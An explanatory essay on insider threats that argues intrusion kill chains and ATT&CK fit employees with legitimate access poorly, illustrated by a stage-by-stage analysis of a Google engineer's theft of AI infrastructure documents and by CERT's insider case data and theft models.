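# Insider threat technique catalogs and why intrusion kill chains fit insiders poorly

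## Kill chains, attack techniques and employees with legitimate access

An insider is a person who has or had authorized access to an organization's assets, such as an employee, a contractor or a former administrator whose password still works. Insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access in a way that harms the organization, on purpose or by accident. The problem is far older than computers. Small Wars Journal traces the American version to Benedict Arnold, the Revolutionary War general who defected to the British.

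Security teams answer threats with controls, which are measures that prevent, detect, limit or discourage harmful acts. No team can afford every control, so it starts from a model of what an attacker does and works out which controls would interfere. This process is called control derivation, and much of it draws on two public models. Lockheed Martin's kill chain divides an attack into stages that the attacker completes in order, and ATT&CK, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, catalogs what attackers do on computer systems. The creators of both models had in mind outsiders who have to break in, but an employee already has access. If the model is wrong about that, the list of controls will be wrong too, and the organization may not notice because the list will look complete.

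### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

The phrase "kill chain" comes from US military doctrine, which breaks the process of striking a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to computer intrusions. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, the defense contractor, and their worry was the "advanced persistent threat": well-funded, trained groups that keep trying to get into the same organizations for years, with tools that antivirus software and routine patching do not stop. They divided such an intrusion into seven stages:

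1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a remote access trojan (a hidden program for controlling a computer from afar) into one file, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the target, usually by email attachment, website or USB stick.
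4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, by way of a software flaw or a user who falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the attacker puts the trojan or another backdoor on the machine and so keeps a presence there.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, which gives the attacker "hands on the keyboard" inside the network.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do. Usually this is exfiltration, which means moving data out of the organization's control.

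The paper's case study shows why the model caught on. In March 2009, Lockheed Martin's response team dealt with three malicious emails from one group. The first two, sent a day apart, carried PDFs that exploited a known but still unpatched flaw in Adobe Acrobat. The third came more than two weeks later, with a new sender, new recipients, and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But it came through the same internet address as the second email and contained the same backdoor. The defenders recognized both and blocked the attack.

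Kill chain analysis works against persistent attackers because they must complete seven stages on every attempt and will reuse something, so defenders learn from each failed attempt what to look for next time. If an employee copies a file once, defenders have no earlier attempt to study.

### From stages to controls

Hutchins and colleagues then made a table with the stages as rows and six verbs from US military doctrine on information operations as columns: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Each cell is for a control that would have that effect at that stage. The table below gives their entries, slightly reworded, and omits the "destroy" column, which they left empty.

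| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line antivirus | Queuing | |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Software patch | Data execution prevention | | |
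| Installation | Intrusion detection on the computer | "Chroot" jail (confines a program to one part of the disk) | Antivirus | | |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit (slows connections down) | DNS redirect (sends traffic to a harmless address) |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Quality of service (limits bandwidth) | Honeypot (a decoy system) |

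A team can derive controls most simply by reading along each row of the table, checking which controls it already has, and considering the missing ones for next year's budget. Hutchins and colleagues wanted coverage across the whole table, so that an attacker who changed one tool would still run into defenses elsewhere.

An engineer acting as the attacker could log in with their own account and copy a file they are allowed to open. Of the 22 entries, 19 belong to the first six stages, but the engineer sends no weaponized file, exploits no flaw and installs no trojan. Web analytics can show who is studying the company's public site, which the engineer has no reason to visit. That leaves the bottom row, which lists an audit log, a bandwidth limit and a decoy, and has nothing under denying or disrupting.

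This reading is a little harsh. The table illustrates a method, and a real team would fill in its own. Some entries also happen to work against insiders, since a firewall rule that stops a trojan from contacting its server may also stop an upload to the same address. Still, a team that followed the table as written would spend most of its money on stages the engineer skips.

### ATT&CK and its unordered tactics

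MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project on detecting attackers who had already got into a corporate network. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) counts 96 techniques under 9 tactics in the first public release, in May 2015. The version for business networks has since grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, with 44 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

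A tactic is the immediate goal of an attacker's action, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who wants login credentials (the tactic) and gets them by dumping stored ones from a computer (the technique). A procedure is the exact way someone carried out a technique, such as using the scripting tool PowerShell to scrape passwords from the memory of a particular Windows process. Security people call the three together TTPs.

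The most important difference from the kill chain here is that ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed sequence. MITRE notes that they may not all occur in one intrusion, because attackers change goals as they go. An insider case that involves only two tactics, collecting data and exfiltrating it, therefore fits ATT&CK with no missing steps.

Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK covers how "external adversaries" break into networks and operate there, and its entries come mainly from public reports on such attackers. They also warn against treating it as a checklist. One of its techniques is the use of valid accounts, which they note happens all day in any organization and would rarely justify an alert without further context. For an outsider with a stolen password, that context might be a login from a strange country, but an insider logs in from the usual desk.

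### Model weights and the staff who need them

Developers of advanced AI have a particular reason to care about this. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, though RAND thinks the weights might reveal the architecture. Once the thief has the model running, nobody else can monitor or restrict what it does.

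RAND lists five settings in which model weights are used: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organization runs on its own machines. The people involved are roughly the engineers who run training, the researchers who adjust and study finished models, the people who keep the model running for colleagues and customers, and, in the last setting, some of the customer's own staff. Most of them need a working model but not unrestricted read access to the whole weights file. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorized access at all. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens and thought the weights could not be secure otherwise, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

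*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts model weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. A developer can gather weights, but not know-how, on a few secured servers.

RAND describes its 38 ways of stealing model weights as a subset of a broader cyber kill chain, citing Lockheed Martin. But the 38 include bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job at the developer, and "organizationally approved access", all of which are hard to assign to any of Lockheed Martin's seven stages. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

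### Objections from the FBI and from industry

Patrick Reidy had been the FBI's chief information security officer and had led a team that used technology to find spies and leakers inside the bureau. In July 2013 he spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. On one slide of *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, he wrote that Lockheed Martin's kill chain is "excellent for attacks, but doesn't exactly work for insider threats".

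The slide gives no reasons, but he had given some in March of that year. Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013) reported him saying that insiders are "authorized users doing authorized things for malicious purposes", and that in 20 years of espionage cases nobody had needed to run hacking tools or raise their own privileges. The July slides instead described authorized people doing *unauthorized* things. The wording in Nextgov's report on the July talk, *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), reconciles the two versions: insiders access something they are allowed to access, but do it in a malicious way. The person is permitted to open the file, and the wrong lies in what they mean to do with it. Firewalls, antivirus software and intrusion detection act on the opening of the file, so, in the words of another slide, "No rules are being broken!"

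Reidy's evidence is about people who take information. The FBI had studied 65 espionage cases, and 1.5 percent of the cases it reviewed, which would be one of the 65, involved a system administrator's privileges. On the same slide, he cites a figure from CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, that 90 percent of people who sabotage computer systems were administrators. Saboteurs may well behave more like hackers than spies do. Reidy also didn't reject stages altogether, since his next slide offered his own insider chain.

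A year later, Giora Engel (2014) criticized the model on different grounds in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, calling it "completely malware-focused". He argued that the exploitation stage matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and the installation stage only if there is malware to install. He asked where that left insiders, or an intruder who logs in remotely with no malicious file. He also objected that six of the seven stages describe the break-in, which is quick, while the last can take months and thousands of small steps. He advised anyone attached to the model to concentrate on stage seven.

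Engel had a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends, a system that analyzes changes in user and computer behavior, because he co-founded the behavioral analytics company LightCyber. He also overstates his case when he says defenders can do nothing practical about the first three stages. Lockheed Martin's team had used traces from the weaponization and delivery of earlier emails to block a third email in 2009. He is mostly right about malware, because Hutchins and colleagues define weaponization and installation in terms of trojans and backdoors, which an employee with a password doesn't need.

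His advice also shifts attention to the stage where insiders do their damage, although he gave it with outsiders in mind. Later revisions to the model do the same, and they too were designed for outsiders. In *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, presented at Black Hat in 2016, Malone quoted both critics and added stages for what happens inside the network. Those stages include exploiting internal systems and gaining higher privileges, which still describe an attacker who starts without those privileges.

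### Four assumptions that insiders strain

Four assumptions behind the kill chain help explain why Reidy says it "doesn't exactly work" for insiders. It assumes that the attacker has a boundary to cross, that the stages come in order, that the early stages look different from normal work, and that breaking one link stops the attack.

In Hutchins and colleagues' account, an intruder must build something "to breach a trusted boundary" and then establish a presence on the other side. An employee is already allowed across that boundary. The nearest equivalent is the hiring process, which is a poor place to stop spies. Reidy put the share of the 65 who "came in 'bad'" at about 5 percent, and the rest turned later. Some boundaries remain inside the organization, since most employees may open only part of what it holds. *Reactive or Proactive?* (Stolte, 2018) describes insiders who "jiggle doors"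 by trying to log in to systems outside their role, but insiders who already have the right access don't need to do this.

The order of the kill chain's stages matters because analysts reason backwards through them. If they detect an intruder at stage six, they can assume the first five stages succeeded and look for traces of them. The intruder acts on objectives only "after progressing through the first six phases". An insider has access from the start, often years before intending to misuse it, and may have collected the material as part of the job before deciding to take it. Working backwards from a suspicious download may therefore reveal only ordinary work. Stolte, whose company sold risk analytics, writes that organizations that force insiders into the original model find they have to skip stages.

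At least some of an outsider's early steps, such as emailing an employee a PDF that contains a trojan, have no legitimate purpose. An insider's early steps are searching, reading and downloading, which employees also do as part of their jobs. The FBI looked for a difference in its own logs by comparing a test group, made up of the espionage cases and more than 200 "non-model employees", with a control group of everyone else. Averages across five routes by which data could leave showed no difference between the groups. Comparing people with their own past behavior worked better. In the test group, 21 percent of users had unusual volumes more than once in 90 days, against 12 percent of the control group.

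The difference is real, but an alarm based on it would be weak. At those rates, in a made-up company of 10,000 people with ten thieves among them, the alarm would flag two thieves and about 1,200 of their honest colleagues. Reidy's answer was to add context from the personnel department. According to Nextgov, he told the Black Hat audience that a jump in someone's printing on a Friday afternoon means little, but is worth a look if the person was fired that morning.

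Hutchins and colleagues' last and boldest assumption is that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, because the attacker needs every link. This holds only where the attacker has no way around the blocked link. Reidy lists printing, discs, USB drives, network transfers and email as ways for an insider to get data out, and blocking one leaves the others. Stolte describes a departing employee who is blocked from emailing a file out and tries other methods until one works. Outsiders improvise too, but they may lose their foothold when blocked and have to start again from delivery, while an employee still has an account and access to the office.

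All routes to a theft may still share a step. Theft of model weights is one of the better candidates, because the file is too large for routes such as printing. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as terabytes in size and expected that size to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

### Detection with fewer stages

An attacker who skips stages gives the defender fewer chances to detect the attack. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the defender detects an attacker at each stage with probability 0.3, independently of the other stages. The attacker then gets through one stage undetected with probability 0.7 and through all seven with probability 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. The defender therefore has about a 92 percent chance of catching the attack somewhere in the seven stages, compared with 30 percent at any single stage.

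An engineer with access to the weights can skip five of the kill chain's seven stages: weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, and command and control. That leaves finding the file and taking it. If the defender has an independent 0.3 chance of detecting each stage, the chance of detecting the engineer is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, compared with 92 percent over seven stages with the same equipment. To get back to 92 percent with two stages, the defender would have to detect each with a probability of about 0.71. If the engineer already knows where the file is, only one stage remains, and the chance of detection falls to 30 percent. Even 0.3 may be too high for activity that resembles ordinary work. At 0.1 per stage, the chance of detection over two stages is 19 percent.

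The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably false. An attacker careful enough to avoid one detector will tend to avoid the next, and one broken logging system can disable several detectors at once. In the extreme case, if the same attackers escape at every stage, seven stages catch 30 percent, the same as one. Correlation lowers the outsider's 92 percent chance of detection more than the insider's 51 percent, so the defense against outsiders would be weaker than the calculation suggests and the gap between the two is likely to be smaller.

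Detection also has to come early enough for the defender to respond. A defender who spots a malicious email at the delivery stage has four more stages in which to respond, while one who spots an engineer copying the weights has only until the copying finishes.

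## A Google engineer's theft of AI documents, stage by stage

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential documents about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account. Google found out nearly eight months after he stopped. The fullest official account is the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Its contents are allegations, but in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, and the seven convictions for theft of trade secrets still stand.

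### Notes, uploads and two outside jobs

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, where it trains large AI models. The job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software and the models that ran there.

Ding took notes from his first day. According to The Wire China, which reported on the trial, he used the Notes app on his work MacBook for everything from a self-help book to the details of his projects, and he regularly pasted in text and screenshots from Google's intranet. In August 2020 he started talking to a recruiter in China, who later put him in touch with six companies, without much success. In May 2022 he had a call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that needed a chief technology officer.

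On May 21, 2022, Ding converted 129 of his notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He kept uploading until May 2, 2023, although the charges cover only the period up to April 17. The first charges, in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), mention more than 500 confidential files. Prosecutors had raised the count to more than 1,000 a year later, and eventually to 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of these as trade secrets.

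Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that pasting the documents into notes removed the author identifiers and internal folder names that the company's upload monitoring relied on to flag files. Prosecutors wrote that the method "helped" Ding evade immediate detection, which leaves open whether he chose it for that reason. He had been taking notes this way long before the first upload.

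Rongshu offered him the job in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and stock. He spent five months in China from late October 2022, meeting investors for the startup. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. On November 24, 2023, he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, using slides that advertised his experience with Google's computing platform.

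### An interview, a download and a tip

On December 2, 2023, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account, and this time Google's security staff noticed. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files, some with information about other employees, so the staff suspected that he might be leaving and hoping to take colleagues with him. On December 8 Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned him by video. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. where Ding was, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed an affidavit saying he had permanently deleted any Google information he held, and Fuller closed the case.

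Ding still had the earlier uploads. According to trial evidence summarized in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so the download came after the affidavit. Google's monitoring of its own network and laptops would not have recorded the download, because the files went from a personal account to a personal computer.

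Two days after resigning, Ding tried to open a series of internal documents but lacked permission for some of them. That night someone outside Google told the company about his talk in Beijing. Google suspended his network access about an hour later, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning Ding got into the building on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop before Google locked it. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

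On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison for the thefts. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing the conviction.

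### The case against the seven stages

The table maps the case onto Lockheed Martin's kill chain. It splits the last stage into three because Google had very different chances of catching Ding during the copying, uploading and downloading.

| Stage | What Ding did | Did it differ from ordinary work? | Control that could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Read internal documents | No, until he asked for documents he had no permission to open, after resigning | Narrower access to documents |
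| Weaponization | Nothing | | None |
| Delivery | Nothing | | None |
| Exploitation | Nothing | | None |
| Installation | Nothing that gave him access | | None |
| Command and control | Nothing; he logged in as himself | | None |
| Actions on objectives: copying | Pasted text and screenshots into notes | Hardly; he had always taken notes | Limits on copying from sensitive documents |
| Actions on objectives: upload | Sent PDFs to personal accounts | Yes, in where the files went | A block on personal accounts, or a review of past uploads |
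| Actions on objectives: download | Saved the files to his own computer | Yes, but out of Google's sight | None by then |

Five of the kill chain's seven stages are missing. Converting the documents to PDF resembles weaponization only in that Ding was packing material into a file. The PDFs carried documents out of Google and contained no malware, so an antivirus scan would have found them clean. Installation has a closer match. Prosecutors said that in 2023 Ding put a voice changer on his work laptop, the day before a reference call in which he apparently meant to pose as a Google vice president. A control on unapproved software might have caught that, but the main uploads were over by then, and the program had nothing to do with getting access.

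Of the 22 entries in Hutchins and colleagues' table of controls, 16 would have had nothing to act on. These are all the entries for the five stages missing from Ding's theft except the firewall rules, and they include antivirus, software patches, the proxy filter, network intrusion detection and the DNS redirect. Web analytics would also have missed him, because he was reading the intranet. A firewall rule could have blocked his uploads, but they went to Google's own cloud service, which its staff presumably needed for work. Google also required two-factor authentication and checked the identity of every device on its network, but these controls correctly let Ding in because he was who he claimed to be.

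Google needs most of these things against outsiders. The mistake would be to count them as protection against an employee like Ding.

### Absent stages and indistinguishable stages

The thief did carry out reconnaissance and copying, but both looked like ordinary work. An alarm for these stages is about as useless as one for a stage that never happens, such as delivery, but for a different reason. The thief never performs delivery, so nothing sets off that alarm, while reading design documents sets one off no more often for the thief than for honest colleagues.

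Prevention depends on whether a stage is absent or indistinguishable from legitimate work. Blocking malicious email attachments would not have slowed Ding down. Blocking access to the design documents would have stopped him, but it would also have stopped every engineer who needed them. An organization can therefore drop controls for absent stages from its defenses against insiders, but it still needs controls for indistinguishable stages and has to decide how much legitimate work they will disrupt.

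Stages that look like normal work still leave records. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads logs about six million events a day, according to testimony reported by The Wire China. If each PDF counted as one event and the daily volume was similar in 2022, Ding's 129 uploads on the first day were about one event in 46,500, and his 1,255 documents over the whole 346 days were among some two billion events. With that much activity, it is easy to see why nobody picked them out. Google did find the uploads in its records of his past activity once it had a reason to look at him. The FBI found it more useful to compare suspects with their own earlier behavior than with everyone else. That comparison might have exposed Ding sooner, since 129 files in a day is a lot for most people.

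The case also fits poorly with the idea that an attacker forms a goal and then works through stages toward it. Ding collected notes for years before he uploaded any, and nobody can say when he first thought of taking them. Even the trial did not settle his purpose. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's ruling that by September to December 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The charged uploads had ended that April, so an analyst looking for signs of that intent before the theft would have been looking too early.

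### Where a control could have worked

Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how many people could open the documents. Prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury must have accepted that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, since the law requires this for a conviction, but measures that are legally reasonable can still be loose by a security team's standards. Tighter access would have reduced the number of possible thieves, but it would have done less to stop Ding, whose work covered much of the material.

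Google could have made copying harder by showing its most sensitive documents only in a viewer that blocks pasting and screenshots. This would have slowed Ding considerably, since his PDFs included 4,374 screenshots. But it would also have annoyed every engineer who takes notes for legitimate reasons, and it would not have stopped employees from leaving with what they remembered. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding in August 2022 whether confidentiality rules applied to Google's internal library, Ding replied that they covered the documents but not a former employee's knowledge.

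The upload was probably the best point at which to stop Ding. Sending the files to a personal account was plainly unauthorized, whereas Reidy's remark that "No rules are being broken!" fits Ding's reading of the files. Google's monitoring depended on recognizing the content, and Ding's copying had removed the clues. A rule based on the destination would not have needed those clues. If Google had blocked all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, the first batch would have failed on May 21, 2022, though Ding might then have looked for another route.

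Google's clearest missed chance came on December 8, 2023. Fuller already suspected Ding of taking files, so he no longer had to search six million events a day for a suspect and could check more than 18 months of Ding's history instead. Google checked that history three weeks later and found the theft, but in the meantime Ding had downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer.

Knowing about Ding's outside jobs would have helped Google interpret his uploads. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defense answered that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Google's employment agreement banned outside work related to its business, but such a ban relies on employees to report themselves, and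 Ding communicated with the recruiter and with Rongshu over the messaging app WeChat. After the Beijing conference, the organizers published a biography that named him and described his work at Google, about a month before the tip arrived. The judge called this theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A company could search for pages like the biography, or at least make it easy for outsiders to report them, but it can't count on finding them, because a more careful engineer would not have given the talk.

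A control suited to catching outsiders with stolen passwords could have caught Ding. Google compares where employees scan their badges with where they log in, and a mismatch is supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal". While Ding was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge in California on December 4, 6 and 8, the day of Fuller's interview. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google told staff to return to the office, so the signal may have had many innocent causes.

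Theft around resignation is a well-studied pattern, and many companies watch departing staff closely. That would have been too late to prevent the main theft in this case, because when Ding gave notice on December 26, the main batch of files had been outside Google for almost eight months. Cutting off his access that day would have prevented only his last attempts to open documents and probably the deletions. An immediate review of his past uploads would have revealed the theft two or three days before the tip did.

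### Documents rather than weights

Ding took documents about chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them, not model weights, so some of these lessons don't apply to weight theft. He could remove the documents a few at a time because each was useful by itself, and 14,000 pages would probably fit on a USB stick. A weights file can't be pasted into a notes app, and its size should make copying it stand out from ordinary work, at least among staff who use a model without handling the file.

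The defender would have less time to catch someone stealing model weights, however. Ding uploaded documents over 346 days, and Google could have caught him on any of those days, whereas a thief with a fast enough connection might move a weights file in one transfer. The harm would also be more certain. Prosecutors' experts said Ding's documents would let a rival skip large parts of the design process, while a defense expert found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild the system from them. A thief with a complete set of weights and the hardware to run them would have much less left to build.

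## CERT's insider cases and its models of theft

One theft can show how one set of controls failed, but not whether other thieves behave the same way. To find out, CERT, the Carnegie Mellon research group that Reidy cited on saboteurs, has been collecting insider cases since 2001. Its researchers also built models of how an employee comes to steal, which start with the employee's work, ambitions and grievances, before the employee copies any files.

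### From 150 case files to more than 3,000

The collection began as a joint project with the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime as well as protecting the president. CERT supplied computer security experts, and the Secret Service supplied behavioral psychologists and the first 150 case files, which covered incidents from 1996 to 2002. According to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), prosecutors, investigators and convicted insiders also gave the researchers information, so some of what CERT knows about motive may come from the offenders.

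CERT had collected more than 600 cases by 2011 and more than 1,500 by 2018. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) put the total at over 3,000 in the seventh edition of CERT's guide, now called the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. CERT has published the guide since 2005, and this edition recommends 22 practices. The totals reflect how many cases the researchers had gathered, and they had also widened their definition of insider threat to include accidents and workplace violence, so the doubling after 2018 doesn't mean that insider crime doubled.

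### Only cases that ended in court

The collection includes a case only if a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable in a civil suit. Gardner and colleagues use this rule because dependable data on insiders is scarce. Surveys, synthetic data and anonymized company records all have problems with secrecy or validity, while court cases are public and somebody has checked the facts.

Most thefts probably never qualify for the collection, because a company must notice the theft, identify the thief, decide that a public case is worth the embarrassment, and win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies notice 40 percent of thefts, identify the thief in half of those, go to court over a quarter of the thefts where they identify the thief, and win 80 percent of those cases. Then 4 percent of thefts would reach the collection.

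The 4 percent is not a random sample. Careless thieves are easier to catch, and a company can more easily sue someone who joins a competitor than someone who passes files to a foreign intelligence service. An AI developer that worries mainly about spies should expect the collection to underrepresent them. MITRE has tried to avoid part of this problem by gathering data directly from organizations.

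The collection also contains no honest employees, so it can show that many thieves had recently resigned but not how many people resign without taking anything. A security team needs both numbers before it treats a resignation as a warning.

The mix of victims doesn't look much like the AI industry either. Of 1,515 incidents broken down by industry, 28 percent were in finance and insurance, 20 percent in public administration, and 6.5 percent, or about 98 incidents, in information technology. CERT's first study with the Secret Service was about banking and finance, which may explain some of the imbalance.

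### What the case files record

Gardner and colleagues derive seven scenarios from the cases: theft of intellectual property (IP), sabotage of computer systems, fraud, misuse of authorized access, unintentional incidents, national security espionage and workplace violence. Their chart of incident types covers 1,314 incidents of IP theft, fraud and sabotage. They also list the five most common stressors, concerning behaviors and exfiltration methods, with the number of incidents for each.

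| Stressor | Incidents | Concerning behavior | Incidents | Exfiltration method | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 375 | Went to work for a competitor | 89 | Email | 141 |
| Resignation | 245 | Disgruntled | 57 | Removable media | 90 |
| Internal position change | 55 | Suspicious foreign travel | 55 | Paper | 80 |
| Merger or acquisition | 43 | Financial conflict of interest | 53 | Web | 61 |
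| Emerging financial problems | 33 | Physical property theft | 50 | Verbal | 42 |

The guide gives no sample size for these lists, so the counts can't be turned into rates. The counts also combine all types of incident. For example, a fired administrator who wipes a server and an engineer who resigns with source code both have a stressor related to leaving their jobs, but they call for very different precautions.

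Termination and resignation appear far more often than the other three stressors, with 620 mentions against 131. Part of that gap may come from the records, because every employer knows when someone left, but few know when an employee started having money trouble, and courts have little reason to ask about it.

The most common concerning behavior, going to work for a competitor, may come too late to be a warning. Ding, for example, never told Google about his other companies. Only 57 incidents are labeled "disgruntled", which is surprisingly few given how often security advice mentions angry employees. We can't tell from the counts whether anger is less common among insiders than people assume or the case documents seldom mention it.

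Paper and speech make up 122 of the 414 mentions of exfiltration methods, or 29 percent. Neither passes through a firewall or would help someone steal model weights.

### Entitled independents and ambitious leaders

CERT's researchers found sabotage easier to model than theft. In a book chapter published by InformIT, they write that almost every sabotage case showed one distinct pattern. They found no single pattern for IP theft, so they built two overlapping models, with the cases split about evenly between them.

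These models rest on small samples. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) based the first version on 35 cases, and *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) used 48. Both papers call the model preliminary, which seems right for patterns that each come from about two dozen cases.

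The "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and steals information to take to a new job or a side business. The model runs roughly as follows:

1. The employee puts a lot of work into a product and comes to feel that it partly belongs to them.
2. Something makes them want to leave, such as a refused raise or a better offer.
3. They accept another job or start a company.
4. Shortly before leaving, they copy the work, usually with access they already have.
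5. They hide what they did, or simply don't mention it, and the employer may find out later.

Silicon UK quoted Dawn Cappelli, one of the model's creators, on the fourth step. The thieves she had studied were mostly scientists, programmers and engineers, though about 29 percent were salespeople who took customer information. They typically stole what they worked on, and did so "using authorised access, during normal working hours, at work".

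Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job* reports similar findings. 75 percent of the insiders stole material they were authorized to access, and close to 65 percent had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. Most had signed an intellectual property agreement. These agreements may help the employer in court, but they evidently did not prevent the thefts, perhaps because the insiders thought of the material as theirs.

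The "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders to steal for some larger purpose. Such a leader might want to launch a rival product, or to supply a foreign organization:

1. The leader forms a plan that needs more than their own work, perhaps a complete product.
2. They work out which parts they can't reach themselves.
3. They recruit colleagues who can reach those parts.
4. The group gathers the material, often over a longer period and with more effort to hide it.
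5. The leader takes it to the new venture or client.

This model looks more like an outside attack because it includes planning, a search for access the leader lacks, and a collection phase. But it involves no malware or break-in. The leader gains access by persuading people, so network intrusion detection has little to find.

### The 30 days around a departure

CERT's most widely used finding is that many IP thieves stole at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. Infosecurity Magazine put the share at more than half, citing a report that the psychologist Eric Shaw co-wrote. Shaw also helped build CERT's models, so this is not independent confirmation. Cappelli said "most" and counted from the resignation. The starting point matters because someone who gives a month's notice could copy files three weeks before resigning, which is within 30 days of the resignation but not of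 their last day.

Cappelli advised checking what resigning employees had put on removable media and what they had emailed over the previous 30 days. CERT turned this advice into a recommended design for monitoring departing staff. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) argues for that design.

The advice makes sense even though almost everyone who leaves is honest. Suppose a company of 10,000 people loses 1,500 of them in a year and suffers six thefts, four of them by people about to leave. One in 375 leavers is a thief, compared with one in 4,250 of those who stay, so reviewing a leaver is about 11 times as likely to uncover a theft as reviewing anyone else. But 374 of every 375 reviews of leavers will concern someone who took nothing, so the reviews have to be cheap and discreet.

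The phrase "at least some of it" also matters, because an insider may have taken the rest earlier. Ding's last uploads came within 30 days of his resignation, but his main theft had ended long before. A company that finds recent copying should therefore check earlier activity too, and one that finds no copying in the last month should not take that as proof that nothing happened.

### Causes instead of stages

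Lockheed Martin's kill chain begins with reconnaissance, when the attacker already wants something, and analysts use it to work out which actions the attacker still has to take. CERT's models begin earlier and explain how the wish to steal arises. Analysts can use them to identify what is making theft more or less likely, including decisions by managers.

An attacker who fails at one stage of the kill chain fails altogether, but in a causal model each factor only raises or lowers the chance of theft. Suppose six of ten thefts follow a grievance. A company that resolved every grievance would still face the other four thefts, and perhaps some of the six, because people who felt fairly treated might still take their work to a better job.

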